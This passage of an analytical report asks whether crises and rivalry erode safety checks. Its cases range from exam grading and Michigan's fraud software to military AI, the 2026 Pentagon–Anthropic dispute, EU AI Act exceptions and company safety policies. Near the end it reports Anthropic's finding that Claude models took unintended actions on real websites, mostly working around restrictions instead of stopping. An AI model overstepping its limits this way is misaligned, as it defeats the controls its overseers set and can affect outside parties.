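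On 17 August, after protests, the government and Ofqual gave every student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The results for 16-year-olds, due three days later, followed the same rule. The change left universities with more qualified applicants than places and made grades much more generous than in earlier years. England could have avoided some of the confusion by learning from Scotland, which had lowered about a quarter of its teachers' grades on 4 August and reversed the decision a week later.

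| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 45 months from the first project contract | 5 months |
| Testing | No published test of whether fraud findings were right | Trial on 2019 results, published in full only on results day |
| Human review | Often none, or staff using the same decision trees | Teachers ranked students, but nobody checked individual grades |
| Route of appeal | By the claimant, within 30 days of a notice that some never saw | By the school, on narrow grounds |
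| Time to first major correction | 22 months | 4 days |

England corrected its mistake sooner than Michigan because the errors were easier to see and more urgent to fix, not because its appeals were better. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. Parents and schools complained at once, and university places depended on a quick answer. Michigan accused people one at a time over almost two years. Each saw at most one notice and had no way of knowing that most of the others were wrong too. The agency could have seen the pattern in its own appeal results, but it kept the system running.

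### When states dropped the checks

In 2020, American states made the opposite mistake and paid many fraudulent claims. Congress created a temporary benefit for self-employed people and others outside the usual system, and at first applicants could certify their own eligibility without proof of earnings. Quick payment mattered because millions of people had suddenly lost their income, but it also attracted criminals with stolen identities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits. Michigan alone may have lost up to $8.5 billion, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*.

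Many states responded by buying identity checks from a private company, ID.me. Applicants typically photographed an identity document and then their own face, and software compared the two. Those who failed had to speak to an employee by video, sometimes after waiting for hours. Georgia added the service in September 2020, as Valdosta Today reported, about six months after the wave of claims began.

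Strict checks can also hurt honest people. Bridge Michigan reported that claimants' inadvertent errors accounted for 78% of Michigan's improper benefit denials in one year, the highest share in the country. A state could limit both kinds of harm by paying new claimants for two or three weeks while it checked their identities. A false claim would then cost a few weeks of benefits instead of several months, although a gang with thousands of stolen identities could still take a lot in that time.

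## Military technology in the Cuban missile crisis and in the 2020s

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US Air Force put its newest nuclear missiles on alert before it had finished preparing them and checking their safety. Historians can describe the case because the Air Force later released many of its records. Armed forces have also adopted AI quickly in the 2020s, especially in Ukraine and the United States. Much of this adoption is public, but the tests are mostly secret, so it is far easier to show that war and rivalry speed up adoption than to show that they weaken safety checks.

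### Minuteman missiles in October 1962

The new Minuteman missile burned solid fuel, so its crews could launch it almost at once, while crews of the older Atlas missiles had to load propellant first. When the crisis began, the Air Force and its contractors were still preparing the first Minutemen at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. They rushed the first ones onto alert before the crisis ended on 28 October.

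For his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan studied Air Force unit histories and other declassified documents. He found that people at Malmstrom improvised parts of the normal preparation and weakened some of the safeguards against an unauthorised launch. According to Connor's newspaper report on Sagan's findings, *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, this meant officers could have launched the missiles without permission from Washington.

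Sagan used cases like this one to compare two theories about dangerous technology. The first is that a well-run organisation can prevent almost all accidents through backup systems, training and a strong safety culture. The second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow put forward in 1984, is that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complicated and leave little time to correct a mistake. Sagan leaned towards the second theory because he found so many close calls, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the first.

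Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes Sagan's account of an incident at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California during the Cuban missile crisis. While crews there were putting nuclear warheads on missiles, the base went ahead with a previously scheduled test launch of an unarmed Atlas missile. The Soviet Union might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. A crisis can therefore make an ordinary procedure dangerous even when nobody rushes or skips a safety check.

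Defenders of the commanders at Malmstrom can argue that no accident followed and that the risk was worth taking. War could have started any day, and a missile still waiting for its safety checks would have been useless. Commanders also believed that visible readiness would deter a Soviet attack.

The lack of an accident is weak evidence that the hurried alert was safe. An alert with a one in ten chance of causing a disaster would still end safely nine times out of ten. The argument that the alert had benefits is better, but the United States already had more than a hundred long-range missiles and over a thousand bombers, so a few Minutemen added little to its strength. The hurried alert also risked starting a nuclear war. A hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of a war that kills 100 million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and the commanders would have needed good reason to think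 that a few extra missiles saved more than that.

Diligence probably eroded here. If Sagan is right, officers also made the choice without the president, whose authority the safeguards were meant to protect.

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on weapons that can choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

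The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Under the 2023 version, the department's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second review, with the acquisition chief in place of the research chief, is required before the weapon is used in the field. Some defensive weapons are exempt from these reviews, such as a ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

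The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, for urgent military need. This waiver resembles the emergency authorisation of a medical product, but the FDA explained its COVID-19 vaccine decisions in public, while the Pentagon does not normally publish its reviews or waivers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon uses the waiver only for real emergencies. A defence law from December 2024 requires annual reports to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

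Most of the AI that American forces use falls outside the directive's senior review, which applies to autonomous weapons. A program that analyses satellite images and suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer decides whether to attack, even if the officer has only seconds to look at each suggestion.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the American military. In it, the Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

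The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification", and the strategy sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. According to Air University, Hegseth said in a speech that such barriers were "now treated as operational risks".

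The strategy is unusually direct evidence that rivalry puts pressure on safety checks, but it doesn't show that any particular system went into use untested. Some barriers may have been pointless paperwork, and a faster process can still be careful. A company could also give the military a model before releasing it to the public, which would leave more than 30 days for testing.

Hegseth could be right about the balance of risks in some cases. If a program that summarises office documents makes mistakes, its users can usually correct them, so months of testing would be a waste. But the strategy applies the same judgement to AI that helps with "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It doesn't estimate how much harm delay or a faulty system could do in either case.

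It also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and predicts that the race in military AI will last for the foreseeable future. An emergency rule is easier to defend when it ends with the emergency. A race has no obvious end, so officials might never restore a check they waive because of it.

Managers will have more reason to be fast than to be careful, the same imbalance that the FDA's review deadlines created. They must report every month on how quickly their projects deploy AI, and the department will base later funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The unclassified strategy has no similar measure of errors or accidents.

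The clearest public sign of weaker checks came in May 2025, before the strategy, when Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that independently oversees the testing of major weapons, including those with AI. MIT Technology Review reported that the office's staff would fall from 94 to about 45. Hegseth said the cuts would save money and remove duplicated work. The army, navy and air force still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so they have more reason than an independent office to overlook a fault.

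Pressure from a rival does not always produce new technology on time. In August 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator programme to counter China, promising thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. By the deadline, the programme had reportedly delivered hundreds.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

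Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He had offered to work with the department to make it more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

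Earlier that day the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

Two incidents had made officials more suspicious of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said that at a December 2025 meeting the company had expected the military to call it for permission whenever it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working.

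On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, the department would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the department was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

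### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin set one designation aside on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not shown the matter was too urgent to hear from the company first. The government's only justification for the designation was a four-page memo, and nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a milder measure.

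Lin also said that before each new version of Claude goes into use, the department and the companies that run the computers test it separately, without Anthropic's supervision. Once a version is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how people use it. The government did not dispute this evidence.

A court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the military would need new versions of Claude and that the company shapes each one through training. It said the law did not require a bad motive, because the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge,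 Karen Henderson, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials from both parties supported the request, according to Vincent (2026) of the news site DefenseScoop. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The Washington designation remains in force.

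The department has already switched to other suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Citing the BBC, the South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that it stopped using Claude by early October, later than planned because so many of its systems relied on the model.

### Did the department weaken a safety check?

Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the company could not enforce through the software, so removing them took away less protection than one might think from the argument over them. A supplier's limits are also a poor substitute for public law, because they would let a private company's managers decide what an elected government may do.

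But a company that trains a model knows a lot about how it fails, and its customer should want to hear about those failures. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the department's demands or risk the same label. That supplier would have a strong reason to keep its doubts about reliability to itself, and its silence would weaken the department's own testing as well.

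Replacing Claude could also be a risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a "fast-tracked" move of all classified AI work to other models. Each of those models should undergo new tests in every system where it replaces Claude. The department may have run these tests, but it has not published the results.

The negotiations began months before the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, so the war did not cause the dispute, but it did affect how the courts handled it. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic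 PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, they sped up the hearing rather than wait for the war to end.

### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine is strong evidence that crises speed up adoption. Its forces were short of trained people, and the government and its allies were willing to pay for anything that worked. In March 2022, within three weeks of the full-scale Russian invasion, Reuters reported that Ukraine had started using free facial recognition software from the American company Clearview AI. Clearview's chief executive said the software should never be the only basis for identifying someone.

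Ukrainian manufacturers were making about two million drones a year by 2024, most of them still flown by a person using remote control. Automation was a response to jamming, which cuts the radio link between the pilot and the drone. With the newer software, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if it loses the signal. In October 2024 a deputy defence minister told Reuters that Ukrainian forces were using dozens of AI systems made in Ukraine to guide drones to their targets.

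The best public figures on performance come from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. She wrote that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures come largely from people who make or use the drones, and they do not show how often the software locked on to the wrong object.

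According to Bondar, people were still choosing the targets, and full autonomy remained a goal. There may have been exceptions. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had confirmed small-scale use of its drones to find and attack targets without human oversight. But Saker was promoting its product, and nobody has published records to verify this.

If the pilot loses the signal after choosing the target, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. But human control is also weaker than that label suggests, because nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view two seconds later.

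Ukraine shortened its approval procedures for new drones during the war, which was probably reasonable for steering software. Each week of delay means more soldiers die, and the most common failure is a drone that misses and is wasted. Short tests are harder to justify for software that chooses targets, especially near civilians. The public record doesn't show how Ukraine's tests differ between the two kinds of software.

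There is even less information about American forces in Iran. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said humans made the final decisions. To judge how much protection human review gives, outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each suggested target and how many they rejected. Human review did not prevent thousands of wrong fraud findings in Michigan, and an officer who approves almost everything the software suggests would also provide little protection.

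### Is combat a good test?

Some people argue that combat makes long testing unnecessary because it is the hardest test there is. The enemy is trying to defeat the system, the weather is bad, the users are tired, and soldiers quickly find out when something doesn't work. Hegseth's strategy relies on this idea when it calls for giving AI to troops and collecting feedback "within days not years".

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that many small drones from American start-ups had performed badly in Ukraine, although some had met the Pentagon's requirements. The drones were expensive, often broke down and could not cope with Russian jamming. Ukrainian manufacturers, who heard from soldiers constantly, could change their designs within weeks.

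But combat is a much better test of whether a weapon works than of whether it attacks the right people. Soldiers notice when a drone falls out of the sky, but they may never learn that one hit a farmer's truck, because the explosion destroys the camera and the wreck lies behind enemy lines.

A weapon that rarely makes mistakes at the front can make many elsewhere. Suppose software correctly marks 90% of military vehicles as targets but also wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles. It scans 1,000 vehicles on a front line that most civilians have left, then 1,000 in a town.

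| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Civilian share of marked vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 950 | 50 | 855 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Town | 50 | 950 | 45 | 19 | 30% |

The software is equally accurate in both places. After a year of combat at the front, its users might conclude that it almost never makes a mistake, yet in the town nearly a third of the targets it picked would be civilian. Antibody tests had the same problem in places with few infections. Testers could find the problem before the software reached the town by showing it many civilian vehicles, which would take time but endanger nobody.

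It can take the deaths of friendly forces for combat to reveal such an error, as happened with the Patriot air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the British jet for an enemy missile, and its crew had very little time to question that. Investigators in both countries examined the deaths, and a Pentagon advisory board recommended in 2005 that operators have more control over the system. The inquiries happened because the victims were on the same side as the people who fired. When the victims are foreign civilians, an army has to look for its mistakes itself, and it has the least time to do that during a war.

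## Emergency exceptions in AI rules and company safety policies

The Pentagon can waive its senior review of autonomous weapons for urgent military need. Civilian AI rules in Europe and the United States also have exceptions, as do AI companies' own safety policies. The wording of these exceptions matters because officials may have no time to write better rules once a crisis starts. The European exceptions require some public danger, while the companies' exceptions depend on what their competitors do.

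### How Article 46 works

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone programs, such as those for hiring staff or deciding who gets public benefits, and others are safety components of products such as lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

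Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows people to use a high-risk AI system before its conformity assessment is finished. The national regulator that supervises AI products must first approve a reasoned request, and can do so only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial assets and infrastructure. A pandemic or an attack on the power grid would clearly qualify, while an ordinary recession probably would not.

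The permission covers one system in one country for a limited period while the assessment continues. There is no maximum number of days, but the company must complete the assessment "without undue delay".

The regulator must then inform the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the permission breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and makes the final decision. Article 46 does not suspend the permission during this process. The regulator must withdraw any permission that the Commission finds unjustified.

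Police and civil protection agencies can start using a system and request permission during or after its use if there are urgent reasons of public security or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. This prevents further use of the results, but it cannot undo an arrest the police have already made.

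Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a regulator permit an AI system before the normal assessment is complete, but only if the regulator concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. This keeps the standard the same, unlike emergency authorisation of a medicine, which lowers the standard of evidence. But because the regulator decides before the assessment is finished, it may have little more to go on than the company's own data.

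Even so, this could be more outside scrutiny than usual. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the only stand-alone systems that can currently require an outside assessor are biometric ones. Companies assess the others themselves.

Article 46 would not cover much of the AI that hospitals might want in another pandemic. For AI in medical devices and several other regulated products, the emergency exceptions are those in the laws on those products.

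### Live face recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live face recognition or similar technology to identify people in public places, with three exceptions. Police can use it to search for missing people and certain victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law to allow this, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

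In a justified emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they have to stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to the national regulators for AI and data protection, and the Commission publishes yearly totals.

The 24-hour limit is easier to enforce than Article 46's "without undue delay", but it can still allow many false matches. If a city's cameras scanned 100,000 innocent people's faces an hour and wrongly matched 0.1% of them to a suspect, there would be 100 false matches an hour, or 2,400 before the police had to apply for authorisation.

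### Waivers in American agencies

The White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), contains the main American rules on civilian agencies' own use of AI. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, have someone who did not help develop it review its likely effects, and monitor it once it is in use. Where appropriate, they must also give people a human review and a chance to appeal.

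Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must conclude in writing that following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second reason does not require an emergency. A backlog of benefit claims might be enough, since the memorandum does not define "unacceptable".

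The officer must report the waiver and the evidence for it to the White House budget office within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons where the law and government policy allow. The officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid, but can renew it indefinitely. There is no procedure for an outsider to object.

The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. An officer who has spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt a system may be reluctant to admit that it needs another three months of testing. The armed forces' own weapons testers have the same conflict of interest.

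Agencies can also avoid the minimum requirements by running a pilot "of limited scale and duration". The chief AI officer must approve it, and the agency must still follow the requirements where practicable and let people opt out when possible. But the memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot.

The rules exclude systems that only follow rules written by people, so they would not have covered Michigan's fraud software even if a federal agency had used it. An agency could therefore use such software to automate thousands of decisions in a crisis without needing a waiver.

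### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU planned to apply its duties for high-risk AI to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law delaying these duties took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

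The European Union gave administrative reasons for the postponement. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national regulators and assessment bodies. Applying the duties on time would therefore have cost companies more than lawmakers had expected. The regulation does not mention a recession, a war or a pandemic, so the postponement is not evidence that crises weaken safety checks.

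It was reasonable to postpone outside assessments that nobody was ready to carry out. The case for postponing the other duties is weaker, because a company can test a hiring program for accuracy without waiting for an official standard.

Some effects will outlast the delay. If a company starts selling a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but systems for other buyers that go on sale during the extra 16 months could remain exempt for many years.

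Article 46 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties it provides an exception to have not yet begun. An organisation that wants to use a new stand-alone system in an emergency before December 2027 will therefore rarely need the exception.

The same law also made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

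### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

No general US law requires AI companies to test a new model against a federal safety standard before release, so their own policies matter a lot. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development.

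In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its safety policy.

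The argument for the exception is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once criminals can use another model that lacks them. Critics of the exception include Max Tegmark, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new framework an improvement but objected that it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Without a definite standard, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its requirements.

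Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum to the company, but the reasons it gave were about other AI developers, not the military.

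Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains those reasons. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

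The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models. It can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

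This argument works best for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. But it can lead every company in an industry to drop its safeguards. Suppose five companies sell similar models and an attacker needs only one unprotected model to cause harm. Once one company drops its safeguards, the other four can correctly claim that dropping theirs would add almost nothing to the expected loss. After all five have done so, no company can prevent the loss by restoring its own safeguards, although they could prevent it if they all restored theirs.

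The argument is much weaker for accidents. If Anthropic's model sabotages a customer's computers, that harm adds to any harm a competitor's model causes.

Anthropic has made some promises that could help avoid this trap. It will delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when all relevant competitors have strong safeguards. But it has made no such promise for when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. Outside the cases its promises cover, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

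These promises cover models that can do the work of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the promises could matter soon.

Critics have accused Anthropic of breaking its word. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders now expected the company to take no safety measure that would seriously interfere with its business.

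The change was large, but the old policy already had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Later versions had a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish more about its risks but gives it more freedom to accept them.

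### Has testing become shorter?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The Decoder describes OpenAI's framework as combining automated tests with more detailed reviews.

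Faster tests can justify a shorter schedule. Suppose that, in normal times, automation finds defects four times as quickly, so τ in the earlier formula for the best testing time falls from 4 weeks to 1. The best testing time then falls from 6.4 weeks to 3.0, and the chance of releasing a defect falls from 2% to 0.5%. Justifying a cut from six months to a few days would require a far greater increase in testing speed, and some dangerous abilities may appear only after people have spent weeks experimenting with a model. The reports are concerning, but they do not show which defects OpenAI missed because it had less time.

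They are also evidence about commercial competition rather than crises. A company that releases a model a month late may lose customers, but the public usually loses much less because it can use a competitor's model. Competition therefore makes delay more harmful mainly to the company. Like the military race, it also has no natural end.

Governments sometimes treat the race between American and Chinese companies as a crisis, as Hegseth's military strategy does. But the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do not depend on a national emergency or on where a competitor is based.

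### Alarm can also tighten checks

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought the effects were minimal, but it responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

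The suspension protects outsiders from the tests, but it could make the tests less informative, because a model may behave differently on an imitation of the internet, especially if it recognises it as one. Anthropic will have to build realistic substitutes to find the same problems safely.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. The companies had already told the government and believed the public was in no immediate danger. They restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause.

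The joint statement is good evidence that competitors can tighten safeguards together, even while racing to release better models. But the restrictions also prevent outside experts from learning about weaknesses they could otherwise check or repair. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

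In both cases, the technology itself caused the alarm. In a pandemic or a war, by contrast, the disease or the enemy is the obvious danger and new technology looks like part of the solution, so officials are more likely to worry about delay.

### The exceptions compared

| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Checks that remain | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46 permission | Exceptional need to protect security, life, health, the environment or key assets | National regulator, subject to the Commission | Until the assessment is finished | Regulator must find that the system meets the requirements | Notice to the Commission and member states, not the public |
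| Article 46 urgent use | Urgent security need or imminent threat to life | Police or civil protection agency, then the regulator | Must request permission without undue delay | Review during or after use; results discarded if refused | Same notice, without sensitive police data |
| Article 5 urgent biometric use | Urgent need for one of the permitted purposes | Police, then a judge or independent authority | Must apply within 24 hours | Later review; data deleted if refused | Yearly totals |
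| M-25-21 waiver | A requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work | Agency's chief AI officer | None, but yearly certification | All requirements not waived | Public summary where law and policy allow |
| M-25-21 pilot | A trial of limited scale and duration | Agency's chief AI officer | No fixed limit | Requirements followed where practicable | No separate public notice |
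| OpenAI's competitor clause | Competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | None | No meaningful increase in overall risk; more protective safeguards | Public acknowledgement |
| Anthropic's argument about added risk | High risk across the industry, to which Anthropic believes it adds little | Chief executive, safety policy officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Risk report, with outside review in some cases | Report with a comparison of competitors; some parts may be secret |

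## A future recession with present-day AI

An ordinary recession could lead firms to use more AI, even though it would not trigger most of the emergency exceptions in AI rules. Some economists expect companies to replace many office workers with AI in the next downturn. That is plausible because firms can rent AI with little money up front, although reorganising work around it is still slow. Nobody can test the forecast yet, because the United States has had no recession since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some evidence on safety checks comes from one software company under pressure to produce more, where people now review a much smaller share of new code.

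### Two versions of the forecast

In August 2025 Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, applied the opportunity-cost argument to AI. Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge* quotes his reasoning that firms face "a costly adaptation process" before AI can replace workers, and that they lose less output if they adapt during a recession. Tasci therefore thought the next recession might bring large-scale job losses in occupations that consist mainly of non-routine mental work.

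As evidence, Axios cites American manufacturing, where employment fell 26% between 2000 and 2019, mostly in steep drops around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. But steady automation combined with ordinary layoffs would produce the same pattern.

NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) adds that AI could cause the recession itself. Investors can be right that a technology is revolutionary and still pay too much for it, as they did with American railways before the crash of 1873. If they have borrowed heavily, the debts remain when share prices fall, and the losses can spread to the rest of the economy. Businesses would then have to cut costs just as competition between AI companies was making AI cheaper, so workers would still lose their jobs to AI even though investors had lost money on it.

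NPR cites a J.P. Morgan analysis in which 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 since early 2024. AI companies are also borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars. NPR acknowledges that neither fact proves there is a bubble. The dot-com crash of the early 2000s led to only a mild recession, partly because companies had borrowed less. The evidence that firms would automate in a recession is weaker. NPR relies on studies of past recessions, including the finding that 88% of the fall in routine employment happened around them. That timing doesn't establish what caused the job losses.

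Barr (2026), an official at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also considered an AI bust in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, describing a scenario in which AI stops improving or investment in it suddenly ends. He thought the main danger would move from jobs to the financial system, because businesses that saw no quick benefit might lose interest in AI. This is nearly the opposite of NPR's prediction. The outcome depends on why the bust happens. Businesses have a strong reason to replace workers if AI works well but competition keeps it from being profitable for the companies selling it, and little reason to do so if AI disappoints them.

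The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, raised a similar possibility in November 2026, saying that falling share prices could lead to a slowdown and higher unemployment. According to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), he presented this as an illustration, not a forecast.

### When payroll is the fixed cost

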